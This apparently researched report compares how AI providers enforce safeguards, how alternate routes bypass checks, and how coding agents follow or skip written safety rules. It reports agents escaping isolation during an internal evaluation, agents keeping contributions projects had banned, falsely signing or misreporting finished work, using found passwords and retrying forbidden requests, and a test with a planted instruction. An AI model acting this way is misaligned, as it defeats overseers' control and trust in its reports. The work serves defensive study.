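Anthropic sells one model as two products with different checks. It released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026, and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers some requests in place of Fable. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists these as certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation,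 which means training a model on another model's output.

Anthropic's November 2026 announcement describes a similar pair, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which again share one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

The check is mandatory for a developer who has access only to Fable. But it is part of the Fable product, and the underlying model answers some of the same requests when they come through Mythos. The safeguard therefore depends on whom Anthropic admits to Mythos and how well those customers protect their access. Tests of either product also provide little evidence about what users of the other can obtain.

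The table lists the checks in rough order of how much they ask of the developer.

| Check | As of | Who must act | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | Nov 2026 | Developer calls it and acts on the flag | The reply goes out without this check |
| OpenAI `moderation` parameter | Nov 2026 | Developer adds it and acts on the scores | The reply goes out without this check |
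| Agents SDK guardrails | Nov 2026 | Developer attaches each one to the right agent or tool | The agent runs without them |
| Bedrock guardrail named in the request | Undated | Developer names it every time | The model answers without it |
| LiteLLM guardrail | Dec 2026 | Caller names it, or operator sets `default_on` | The request passes without it |
| Cloudflare guardrails | Undated | Customer switches them on | The request passes without them |
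| Gemini adjustable filters | Oct 2026 | Developer sets a threshold | The filters stay off |
| Bedrock guardrail required for the organisation | Apr 2026 | Administrator sets a policy once | Each developer's choice decides |
| Azure content filters | Undated | Nobody | The filters run at medium severity |
| Gemini core protections | Oct 2026 | Nobody | The protections run |
| OpenAI classifiers for GPT-5 and later | Nov 2026 | Nobody | The classifiers run |
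| Claude Fable safeguards | Nov 2026 | Nobody | The safeguards run |

### The case for optional checks

One sensible reason for providers to let developers adjust or omit a check is that filters block harmless requests. Anthropic said in June 2026 that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. When a check is mandatory, every customer has to accept its mistakes. OpenAI's moderation guide warns that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content, so an application that blocked every flagged reply would sometimes hide the model's refusals.

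Some users need material that a general filter is meant to block. Elhanafy (2025), a developer, asked on Microsoft's forum for help with a medical agent on Azure that had to recognise signs of self-harm and call the right tool. Even with the self-harm filter at its lowest level of blocking, the agent sometimes ignored its instructions or failed to finish. Google gives the milder example of a video game whose dialogue may need more dangerous content. Microsoft lets Copilot users turn off harmful-content protection within a conversation, for instance to summarise offensive material, if their administrator allows it.

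Checks also cost money and take time. AWS charges for each guardrail that an organisation enforces, and when a guardrail blocks a reply, the customer pays for both the check and the reply. OpenAI starts guardrails and the model together to reduce waiting, but a tool may then run before the guardrail has finished.

These are reasons to let developers change a check, but most of them do not justify leaving it off by default. Egele and colleagues found in their study of Android encryption that many developers accept whatever default they are given. Android's documentation did not mention its unsafe default, though, whereas Google states Gemini's openly. It is unclear how many Gemini developers have changed their filter settings, but Google advises them to leave the settings alone unless they have a consistent need, so most probably have not turned the filters on.

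Google leaves the extra filters off by default because it says its models are safe enough without them. A sample program in its Cloud documentation tells Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. With the strictest filter settings, the sample output shows a reply blocked as probable harassment. With the default settings, the user would have received it. The example shows that the filter can block replies that the model's training lets through, but it also supports Google's decision to leave the filter off, because insults aimed at the universe were unlikely to harm anyone.

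Azure's filters are on by default for everyone, but a customer with a good reason can ask to remove them, which addresses much of the argument about expert uses. This works only if Microsoft grants the exceptions. According to Microsoft's documentation, only "managed customers" may apply for full control of the filters, and it is not currently possible to become one. Experts who cannot turn off a default filter may switch to another provider, much as programmers can abandon a safe encryption library because its documentation is poor.

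A developer who finds a filter annoying may turn it off if the provider allows it, even if the filter is on by default. Providers have mostly stopped allowing this for the gravest harms, where one unchecked request may be enough. Google's permanent protections, OpenAI's classifiers and Fable's safeguards all address dangers in areas such as weapons, biology or cyberattacks, and the companies accept blocking some harmless requests in these areas. OpenAI and Google leave much more of the decision to the developer for hateful or violent text, where a single miss usually matters less.

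## Second routes to the same capability

A check can be mandatory at one entry point and absent at another. Suppose a bank's website requires every customer to enter a code from their phone, but its old mobile app still accepts a password alone. A test of the website would find nothing wrong, because nobody can skip the code there, but anyone with a stolen password could still log in through the app.

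### The alternate-path weakness

MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses has two entries for this problem. *CWE-288* describes a product that requires authentication but has "an alternate path or channel that does not require authentication". In one example, a product locked out people who guessed too many passwords on its login screen, but not those who guessed through its API. *CWE-424* is broader and covers any failure to protect every path to a restricted function or resource. MITRE lists it under "Not Using Complete Mediation", so it describes a breach of Saltzer and Schroeder's rule.

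MITRE's *CWE-602* describes a different mistake, in which a server relies on the user's device to run a check meant to protect the server. For example, a program on the user's computer logs the user in and then sends a separate command to change their address. The server assumes the login succeeded, so it would also obey an altered program that never logged in.

The two mistakes need different fixes. A server that relies on the user's device for the check has to run the check itself. When the server already has a working check but other routes bypass it, the team has to send those routes through the check or close them. For CWE-288, MITRE recommends sending all access through a "single choke point".

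### How routes multiply

Most extra routes exist for good reasons. A company keeps an old protocol because customers own equipment that needs it. It adds one endpoint for large overnight batches, another for streamed replies, and a tool with wider powers for administrators. Separate teams build the website and the mobile app. All of these may reach the same database or model through different code, and a check written for one does not automatically apply to the others. For example, a gateway's guardrail may cover chat but not embeddings.

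A general-purpose command can also overlap with a specific one. *CWE-424*, a list of reported flaws on cve.yack.one, includes an October 2026 entry for OpenStack Ironic, which manages physical servers. Ironic had a dedicated endpoint for putting a server into maintenance, but some users could change the same setting through the general command for editing a server's record.

Internal use is another route, and safeguards that apply only to customers' requests offer no protection against it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI was evaluating agents internally with reduced safeguards on the model. The agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

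### Multi-factor login and old mail protocols

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Older mail protocols such as POP and IMAP traditionally used *basic authentication*, in which the mail program sends the username and password with every request and the server cannot request a code. Microsoft's business mail service accepted both kinds of login for years, so an organisation could require a code from everyone who read mail in a browser, while anyone with the password to a mailbox could still open it through an older protocol.

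Attackers used the old route heavily, according to figures from Microsoft's login traffic in *New tools to block legacy authentication in your organization* (Weinert and Wood, 2020). More than 99% of password spray attacks, which try a few likely passwords on many accounts, used legacy protocols, as did more than 97% of credential stuffing attacks, which try stolen pairs of usernames and passwords. Accounts in organisations that had disabled these protocols had 67% fewer compromises.

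The 67% is the best of these figures for judging whether closing the route helped, but it compares organisations that chose to close it with others that did not. Those that closed it may have been more careful in general. In another post, Microsoft says only that disabling the old logins "correlates" with the lower risk.

Many administrators probably thought they had already closed the route. By default, policies in Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of login rules, did not apply to old mail programs. Simons and Wood of Microsoft reported that fewer than 16% of organisations with Conditional Access had policies that covered these logins. Microsoft then changed the default for new policies but left existing ones unchanged. Conditional Access also cost extra (The Register, 2020), though Microsoft offered customers without it a simpler setting called "security defaults".

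Microsoft eventually stopped letting customers choose whether to keep the old logins. It had announced in 2019 that it would remove them in October 2020, but it postponed the deadline by two years. Microsoft's *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online* (2022) set out the final plan. From 1 October 2022, Microsoft would pick customers at random and switch off basic authentication for eight protocols and services. Customers could turn each one back on once, until the end of December, before Microsoft switched it off permanently in January 2023. Some customers still did not know about the change after three years of notices.

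According to Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online*, nobody, including Microsoft's support staff, can now restore basic authentication to the protocols Microsoft removed it from. Microsoft made an exception for SMTP AUTH, which programs and devices use to send mail, and disabled it only for customers who were not using it. *Exchange Online to retire Basic auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)* (2024) set a September 2025 deadline for ending this exception, which Microsoft later moved to April 2026. *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026) postponed it again. Microsoft will now turn the route off by default for existing customers at the end of December 2026, but administrators will be able to turn it back on. Microsoft will not announce a final removal date until the second half of 2027.

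Password spraying has continued through other routes. Huntress' *No (Bad) CAP* (2026) describes a June 2026 campaign against the security company's customers. The attackers used a login method for Azure's command-line tool that sends a password directly and cannot prompt for a second factor. They made more than 81 million attempts in two weeks and got into at least 78 accounts at 64 organisations.

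On the worst day, attackers compromised accounts at 23 businesses, of which 15 had multi-factor policies and eight had none. Some of the policies covered only certain applications or groups of users, others exempted logins from trusted locations, and two were still in a trial mode that recorded violations without blocking them. Huntress recommends requiring a second factor for all users, cloud applications and types of client program, or blocking the login.

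### The Next.js middleware flaw

Next.js is a framework maintained by Vercel for building web applications. Its *middleware* is code that runs before a request reaches a page, so a developer can write a login check once and apply it to the whole site.

Middleware sometimes has to request a page from its own application, which could start an endless loop if each request triggered the middleware again. Next.js prevented such loops with an internal marker showing that the middleware had already run. The flaw, CVE-2025-29927, was that Next.js also accepted this marker on requests from outside. A visitor could therefore send a marker meant for the framework's own requests and reach a page without going through the middleware's login check. Applications that checked logins again after the middleware were not exposed in this way.

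According to Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025), two researchers reported the flaw on 27 February 2025, but their first report covered only old versions, so Vercel gave it low priority. The Next.js team began work on 14 March and released fixes for the two newest major versions on 17 and 18 March. Vercel disclosed the flaw publicly on 21 March. Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025) reports that fixes for versions 13 and 12 followed on 22 and 23 March, so users of those versions had no fix for more than a day after the disclosure. Until they upgraded, operators could protect an application by blocking outside requests that carried the marker.

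The flaw affected applications that companies hosted themselves using Next.js's standard server. Applications hosted on Vercel and Netlify were safe because those services handled routing in a separate system. Nobody had designed that separation to stop this attack, so Vercel accurately calls itself "incidentally invulnerable". Whether callers could bypass the check therefore depended on where the application was hosted, even when the application code was the same.

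More bypasses followed. Next.js can load parts of a page in advance from separate addresses. OSV's *GHSA-267c-6grr-h53f* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, describes how these addresses could lead to a protected page without matching the middleware's rule for it. The fix added the addresses to the rule automatically. OSV's *GHSA-26hh-7cqf-hhc6* (2026), published the same day in May 2026, reports that the fix did not work for some applications built with Turbopack. OSV's *CVE-2026-44573* (2026) covers a similar bypass in sites set up for several languages, and Corgea's *GHSA-6gpp-xcg3-4w24* covers another involving Turbopack and language settings.

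In its postmortem, Vercel advises developers not to make middleware their only protection. Next.js now recommends running most security checks as close as possible to the data, and suggests a *data access layer*, an internal library that checks the user's permission before it returns or changes anything. Bellen (2024) recommended such a layer on Vercel's site before the 2025 flaw, in *Securing data in your Next.js app with Okta and OpenFGA*.

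A check near the data also covers routes that a check on the page would miss. In an example from the framework's security guide, only administrators can open an administration page. The page has a button that deletes records through a *server action*, a function that the browser can call on the server. Somebody can call this function without opening the page, so Next.js describes it as "a separate entry point" that has to check the user's permission itself.

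A data access layer is a wrapper around the database, so other code can bypass its check unless only the layer has the database password. The guide tells auditors to confirm that no code outside the layer imports the database library or reads the secret keys.

### Grok's image editing and the value of partial coverage

In January 2026, X restricted image editing with Grok, xAI's chatbot, after complaints that people were using it to make sexualised pictures of real people. Press reports said the restrictions differed between X and the standalone Grok service. A user who was refused an edit on X might therefore have been able to make it in the standalone service.

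Restrictions on X alone could still have reduced the number of these pictures, because some users would not have bothered to switch. But they could not reliably protect any particular person, since one determined user with that person's photograph could still make a picture elsewhere. A regulator counting abusive images and a woman worried about her own photographs could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the restrictions worked.

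Where harm grows with volume, the value of partial coverage depends on how many blocked callers move to an unchecked route. Suppose a share *c* of harmful requests arrives through checked routes, the check stops a share *d* of those, and a share *m* of the stopped requests then gets through elsewhere. If every request does equal harm, the check reduces total harm by a fraction *c* × *d* × (1 − *m*).

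For example, if 80% of spam arrives through checked routes and the check stops 90% of it, total spam falls by 72% if none of the blocked messages get through another way, by 36% if half do, and not at all if they all do. Someone who wants to steal one valuable file will probably look for another route, so *m*, the share of blocked attempts that get through another way, is close to one. It should be much lower for a bored user who asks a chatbot for something offensive.

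Spammers and other automated attackers are harder to classify, because they cause harm through volume but can easily switch routes. The attackers in the June 2026 password campaign lost their internet service on 2 July, after Huntress complained to the provider. By 15 July they had moved to a second provider and then a third, where they were back to about 1.5 million attempts a day. 87% of the accounts they targeted from the second provider had been targets before.

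Other disruptions seem to last longer. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports on Tycoon2FA, a phishing operation whose infrastructure Microsoft disrupted in March 2026. Phishing messages linked to it fell by 74% in May and another 20% in June, to 1.2 million. Some of the senders may have moved to other services, so total phishing may not have fallen as much. Neither case involved a safety check, but both are evidence of how attackers respond when they lose one route.

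The legacy-login figures are more encouraging about partial measures. Organisations that closed the old mail protocols had about two-thirds fewer compromises, even though attackers could still steal accounts in other ways, such as phishing. Even if some of this difference arose because those organisations were more careful in general, closing a heavily used route was probably worthwhile while others were still open.

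### Listing the routes

Checking who uses a capability can reveal the routes to it. Weinert and Wood advise administrators to search their login records for old mail programs and then write a blocking policy in "report-only" mode. For a few days, the system records whom the policy would have blocked but lets everyone through. The administrators can then fix the affected programs or temporarily exempt their users before turning the policy on.

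This method is good at finding legitimate users who would lose access, but it can miss a route that nobody used during those few days. Some routes also leave poor records. Varonis (2026) describes an old login endpoint that Microsoft kept for users of Office 2013. Attackers could use it to test passwords without triggering a newer protection against repeated guesses. It left only partial logs, so an administrator relying on them could easily have underestimated its use.

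A team can instead start from the protected resource and list everything that has the credentials or network access to reach it. The Next.js audit does this for a database within one application. This method can find an unused route as easily as a busy one, but it takes more work in a large company, where copies of an old key may be in many places.

Unused routes are the easiest to close, because nobody depends on them. Microsoft began turning off basic authentication in early 2021 for customers who showed no sign of using it, well before it imposed the change on everyone else. Exemptions are harder to deal with. Microsoft recommends excluding emergency accounts from the policy that blocks old login methods, so that a mistake cannot lock out every administrator. This is sensible, but each excluded account remains a route the policy does not cover, so somebody has to protect it in another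 way.

Even a complete list goes out of date when someone adds a feature, grants an exemption or upgrades a component. The Next.js flaw involving pages loaded in advance first appeared in version 15.2.0, so an upgrade alone could have added the unchecked addresses to a developer's application.

The sample middleware in the Next.js documentation has a list of protected addresses that could go out of date in the same way. The list contains only `/dashboard`, and the middleware looks for an exact match. If a developer later added a page at `/dashboard/billing`, visitors could reach it without logging in unless the developer also added it to the list or checked access elsewhere. A safer version would deny access by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder advised, and list only the public pages.

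## Whether coding agents follow written safety rules

A team that cannot yet close an unchecked route can ask people not to use it. The company in the first example could require in its documentation that all requests to the language model go through `safe_ask`. This is the weakest kind of voluntary check. A wrapper runs its screening code whenever somebody calls it, while a written rule works only if readers find it, remember it and follow it even when it is inconvenient.

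Many of those readers are now *coding agents*, AI systems that complete programming tasks by reading a repository (a project's stored code), editing files and running commands. Teams write instructions for them in a *rules file*, a plain text file in the repository, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md.

### What a rules file does

When a session starts, the agent's software adds the text of the rules file and the user's request to the model's context, which the model works from when it writes code. McMillan notes in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) that the file has no fixed format and no built-in way to confirm that the agent followed it. A team without other tools may therefore not notice when the agent misses a rule.

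Whether a rule reaches the model depends on where the team puts it. Claude Code used to load only CLAUDE.md automatically, so a rule written only in AGENTS.md did not reach it unless CLAUDE.md imported that file. It loads rules files from subfolders only when it works in those folders. Agents generally do not load a project's contribution guide or other documentation automatically, so rules written there reach them only if they open the document.

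Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, counted rules files in 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories in October 2026, four weeks after Claude Code started to read AGENTS.md. Of these repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their main folder, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular. The typical set of instructions was about 800 words long, and 78% of sets prohibited something. About three-quarters of the individual instructions gave no reason.

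Few rules files mention security, so in most projects the coding agent has no written safety rule to follow. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of about 2,300 files in which 14.5% covered security and 69.9% covered implementation details. In the paper's own collection, only 99 of 6,552 checkable instructions (1.5%) concerned security.

### How often agents' work matches the rules

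Voria and colleagues compared rules files with what coding agents did in real projects. They collected 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 repositories, and matched each commit with the version of the rules file in force when it was made. Language models extracted the instructions and wrote a script to check each one. The researchers ran these scripts only on commits that touched the relevant type of file, which left 2,053 instructions to evaluate.

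On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but very few instructions had a rate near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and 37.3% never. Some of this split arises because about a quarter of the instructions applied to just one commit, so they could only score 0% or 100%. But among instructions that applied to at least five commits, agents still followed 86% either every time or never.

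This split helps a team with an important rule, because someone who inspects a few commits will probably notice if agents ignore the rule every time. Violations would be harder to catch if agents broke the rule at random, two times in five.

The 59.8% figure is rough. One of the researchers inspected 94 of the scripts by hand and found that only 71% correctly checked their instruction. Some understated compliance by treating an example in the rules file as a literal requirement, while others overstated it by approving a commit when they found nothing relevant in it. The study evaluated only 18 security instructions, too few to estimate compliance with them separately.

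The scripts checked only the finished files. The researchers therefore had to leave out instructions such as "run the linter" (a program that looks for mistakes in code), because running a linter leaves no trace in those files. For the same reason, this method could not show whether an agent followed a rule to run a safety check before acting.

In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents follow projects' written rules by recording everything the agents did. They turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules, each with a program to check it. They then gave 500 programming tasks to eight combinations of model and agent software. The agents solved more than 80% of the tasks but violated 43.1% of the rules that applied. In the runs that solved the task, a reviewer who looked only at the finished code would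 have missed half of the violations, because they occurred in the steps along the way, such as committing code without first running the tests.

### Rules the agent never reads

Dang and colleagues gave the agents the web address of each project's rules and told them to consult the rules before starting. The agents tried to do so in 29% of runs and retrieved at least some of the text in 13%. Some attempts failed for technical reasons, such as the agent's software cutting off long output.

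Coding agents almost never look for written rules unless prompted. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave agents bugs to fix in repositories with rules about AI contributions. When the relevant rule was not in a file that loaded automatically, the agents opened the document containing it in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). Human newcomers may not read the contribution guide either, but a maintainer can explain the rule once and expect them to remember it. A coding agent starts each session without that memory unless someone has written the rule where its software will load it.

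Telling coding agents to read the safety rules prevents only some violations. In a second set of runs, Dang and colleagues placed all the rules in a local file and told the agents to read it. The agents opened the file in 92% of these runs, and nearly all of its text reached the model. Compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points on average, which removed about a fifth of the violations. Even the best combination of model and software still broke 29% of the applicable rules.

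The gain varied greatly by subject. Compliance with rules about commits, such as how to word the summary line, rose from about 60% to almost 90%. These rules are often arbitrary and differ between projects, so an agent is unlikely to guess them, but they are easy to follow once it has read them. A rule such as "call the model through `safe_ask`" may be similar. No agent could guess it, so the company should at least put it in a file that loads automatically.

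### Rules that fade during a session

McMillan measured how reliably an agent follows a simple rule that it has certainly received. He gave Claude Code a rules file that required a particular comment at the start of every function it wrote or changed. The comment had nothing to do with the tasks, and in sessions without the file, the agent added it to none of 1,669 functions, so the rule must have caused any such comments in the other sessions. The agents that Voria and colleagues studied, by contrast, might have done what some instructions said without reading them.

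Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, the rule's position, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these changes had a detectable effect. In the main tests, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent generally added the comment to 60% to 68% of functions. Following the common advice to keep the file short or put important rules first would have made little difference here.

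The task had a larger effect on compliance. The agent marked 71% of functions when it built a new analytics page, but only 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with the odds dropping by an average of 5.6% for each additional function, though the pattern was uneven and one task showed no steady decline. In one type of file for the analytics page, the agent marked 98% of the first three functions and 14% of those after the fifteenth.

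McMillan noticed this decline while analysing the data and had not set out to test it, so it needs confirmation. Newer models may do better. Claude Opus 4.7 marked 82% of its functions, but it ran on a different version of Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference. Even 82% is low for a safety rule. If omissions were independent, an agent that followed the rule 82% of the time would have only a 14% chance of routing ten out of ten language model calls through `safe_ask`.

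### Rules that compete with the task

An agent may also read a rule and still break it because following it would leave the task unfinished. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of rule that open-source projects have written for AI contributions. They gave 106 real issues from 49 repositories to four agents, two of which were versions of Codex with different models. In some runs, they quoted the rule in a file that loaded automatically. In others, they waited until the agent broke the rule, then sent one message naming the rule and asking the agent to correct its work. The ranges below show the lowest and highest rates among the four agents.

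| What the rule requires | Unaided | With the rule quoted | Corrected after a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the use of AI | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run the required tests | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Refuse, because the project bans AI contributions | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Leave a reserved step to a human | 0% | No estimate | 0–33% |

Agents were much more likely to add a step than to withdraw a contribution. One message got nearly all of them to run the tests. But when told that the project banned AI contributions and asked to withdraw, they did so in only 13 of 117 cases. Codex with GPT-5.5 kept its contribution all 30 times.

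The claim in the paper's abstract that agents never refused under any condition is slightly too strong, since GPT-5.5 refused three times when the rule was quoted. The samples are also small. Even a score of 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 12%, and the figures for reserved steps come from nine or ten runs per agent.

Yang and colleagues suggest that developers train coding agents to finish tasks and never reward them for stopping. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The bans they studied were also an extreme case, because obeying one meant abandoning the user's whole request. A company's safety rule usually leaves the agent some acceptable way to do the job, so agents might follow it more often.

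In practice, it matters whether a safety rule requires an agent to add a step or to hold back from one. An agent can obey "screen prompts with `safe_ask`" by adding a call. But if the screening service then rejects a prompt that the task needs, the agent has to stop, even though calling the model directly would let it finish. A team that measured compliance only while the service was accepting prompts could get a high score and learn little about what the agent does after a rejection.

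An agent can also add a required step without achieving its purpose. When told to disclose the use of AI, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude. A simple search for a disclosure would have accepted these false signatures. For rules that ban an action or require human approval, Yang and colleagues recommend controls outside the agent, such as an automatic check that blocks the change.

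### Rules that compete with nearby code

The existing code may also contradict the rules file. In the example, an agent might read that every request must go through `safe_ask` and then open the sales team's tool, which does not use it. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all 33 stayed broken. Teams had often described the design they wanted rather than the one they had.

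An agent that learns from surrounding code might copy the violation, but the evidence for this is weak. Ghimire and Damian found that 0.29% of commits made with an agent's help introduced a violation, compared with 0.16% of other commits, but there were only 14 violations in total, so the difference could easily be chance. McMillan's low score for the sidebar is consistent with this explanation, since that was the only task centred on existing code, but a single task is not enough to establish the cause.

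However, coding agents can follow a rules file over the code it contradicts, at least when the conflict is about how to write something and the agent can finish the task either way. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI received rules files that no longer matched the code. The agents followed the outdated file in about 90% of their choices. When Xu and Wu added one sentence, the agents followed the code in 91% of choices instead.

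### Why following style rules predicts little about safety rules

Results from Dang and colleagues suggest that a team can't tell whether agents follow its safety rules by checking whether they follow its formatting conventions. Agents given only the web address of the rules complied with 84% of the applicable rules on language and framework style, and supplying the rules directly raised that figure by less than two percentage points. Models already write code in the usual style because they learned it in training, so high compliance with style rules is poor evidence that they read or followed the file.

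Compliance with rules about AI contributions, such as disclosing which tools the contributor used, was only 15–21%, rising to 27–31% when the researchers supplied the rules. Like these rules, safety rules often conflict with the agents' habits. A model's training data probably includes many examples that call a provider's library directly and none that use the company's `safe_ask`, so it would tend to call the library directly and skip the checks.

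The comment in McMillan's experiment is a better comparison for a safety rule than a formatting convention is, because the agent never added it by habit. But adding it was easy and never stopped the agent from finishing. A safety rule that sometimes blocks the task is harder to follow, so 60–68% may overestimate compliance with such a rule. Stronger wording or a good explanation might raise compliance, but McMillan did not test either.

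A missed safety rule can also do more harm than a missed formatting rule, which leaves some untidy code for a reviewer to fix. A single unscreened call could leak a customer's card number.

### A rules file compared with a gate

Dhuri set out to compare a rules file directly with a *gate*, a separate program that must approve an action before it can take effect. He published the design in advance and built small projects in which an agent doing an ordinary job would come across something it should leave alone. There were four of these boundaries:

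- a service that refused the agent's request, with a forbidden alternative nearby
- a destructive shortcut
- an instruction planted in material that the agent had to read
- a recommendation to install an invented software package

The coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on five projects for each boundary under three conditions: with no rules file, with a rules file that included a rule about that boundary, and with a neutral file of similar length. Dhuri turned off the prompts these agents normally use to ask a person for permission before acting. Every service and password was fake.

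A gate could stand between the agent and the service at every boundary except the software package. It compared each request with a fixed list, then blocked and recorded the forbidden ones. It did not use a language model, so an agent could not get an exception through persuasion.

The gate recorded forbidden requests in only five of 90 runs, three without a rules file and two with one. OpenCode sent all 11 requests, and the gate blocked every one. In one of the runs with a rules file, OpenCode tried seven times even though it had received the rule that a second person must confirm such an action, which it cited in its final report.

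Dhuri also ran the agents without the gate, but only with the neutral file. Forbidden requests then reached the service in seven of 45 runs, and the service itself refused them in three of those. Six of the seven runs used OpenCode and one used Codex CLI.

The study cannot show how well the rules file would have worked without the gate. Dhuri planned to test the agents with no file and with the rules file, each with and without the gate, but because of an error in his script, both setups ran only with the gate. Comparing five attempts in 90 runs with seven in 45 is also unreliable, because the gate's refusals identified it as a gate, which could have changed what the agent did next. In some runs, the gate also removed the planted instruction before the agent could read it.

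There were also too few runs to show whether the rules file reduced attempts. Each boundary had only 15 runs under each condition, and the difference between three attempts and two is not meaningful. One result hints at an effect. In the five runs where OpenCode had no rules file and could find a password it had not been given for the task, it used the password every time. In five runs with the rules file, no found password reached the service, although the gate blocked one attempt. Dhuri plans to test this with more runs.

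The gate had a perfect record partly because Dhuri designed both the boundaries and the list of requests to block. A real team has to work out in advance what belongs on the list, and the gate will let through anything the team leaves out. The gate also had nothing to block from most of the agents, since Claude Code and Codex CLI made no forbidden requests in their 60 runs behind it. But a team cannot assume that everyone will use a well-behaved agent, and the gate blocked OpenCode's forbidden requests without depending on OpenCode to follow the rules.

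A separate part of the study tested whether a general 278-word rules file improved the agents' code. It added a fourth agent, Gemini CLI, and scored all four with tests they could not see. Dhuri also looked for several kinds of bug and found none, with or without the file, so the file could not have reduced them. He checked whether the agents followed the rules less closely as the work went on, as McMillan had found, but the result was inconclusive.

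The file did lower Codex CLI's score on the hidden tests, from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One rule in the file required payment calls and other requests that a program might send twice to carry a unique key, so that a repeated request would not take effect again. Codex CLI added this requirement to parts of the program where the task had not asked for it, and Dhuri's tests failed because they did not send a key. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex CLI's own tests all passed and it reported that the task was complete, but it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

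Dhuri accepts that Codex CLI's reading was defensible, since the file also told agents to choose the strictest reading of an unclear requirement. He wrote both the rules and the tests, and ran each combination once, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to other projects. But all four agents received identical text, and only one read it this way. A team that adds a strict rule for safety therefore has to test it with every agent its programmers use, and again when the model changes. The model can change without anyone choosing it. Dhuri planned to test Codex CLI with GPT-5.6 Sol, but he did not specify a model, and the program used GPT-6.1 Sol.

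## Whether the code that agents write includes the checks

Many projects have no written rule about using a check, so a coding agent can leave it out without breaking one. Suppose a programmer at the company asks an agent to add a feature that summarises customers' complaints. The agent could send the complaints through `safe_ask` or call the provider's library directly, and the feature would work either way. Most research on agent-written code measures whether the finished code has the protection it needs, without recording which of these routes the agent took. We can still learn a good deal from it about what agents omit and why.

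### How existing code affects new code

In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents write less secure code when the code around it is insecure. In their first experiment, agents built small web applications from a specification, such as a bid tracker for a silent auction. The 96 tasks covered 24 applications, each in four programming frameworks. The project either contained no other applications or already held up to five finished ones that the new application did not need. These existing applications were either secure or had flaws that the new one could also have, such as a missing permission check. The researchers tested and attacked each new application, and counted it as a success only if it worked and every attack failed.

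The three agents' success rate changed with the security of the neighbours, even though nobody had told the agents to look at them. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4 points, a gap of 7.8 points.

The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, including the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code from places that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and asked agents to write it again. Such a flaw can let malformed data crash a program or take control of it. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. An agent succeeded if the project compiled and the data that had triggered the original flaw did no harm.

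The average success rate of the five agents in this experiment was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. In one task from OpenSC, a smart-card program, it read a similar function in another file. Codex copied that function's check that the data would fit in the available space, but wrote no check when the function lacked one.

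The fair comparison between the experiments is 7.8 points against 35.4, since the 3.4-point drop is measured from projects with no neighbours. Sun and colleagues suggest that the second gap is larger because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the job. An agent adding a feature to a company's product usually has to do the same. However, the researchers picked tasks where the agent had similar code to copy, which was true of only 253 of the 804 flaws they screened, so the effect is probably smaller on other tasks. Compiling is a lenient test of whether code works, but both versions faced the same test, so it does not easily explain the gap.

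The new application's security hardly changed when the neighbouring applications had only flaws that could not occur in it, so the agents seem to have copied particular flaws rather than just become careless.

Prompts changed how much the agents copied. In the C and C++ tasks, telling them to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in success rates between secure and insecure projects for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points. The gap was still 11 to 32 points when the prompt warned against bringing in bugs from existing code or gave a general reminder about security. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time in the secure projects but only 68% of the time in the insecure ones. In the web tasks, the warning about bugs also reduced the benefit of secure surrounding code, so it may have made agents rely less on all existing code without helping them tell good examples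 from bad. A rules file that asks agents to match the existing style could therefore do harm in a project whose code skips a check.

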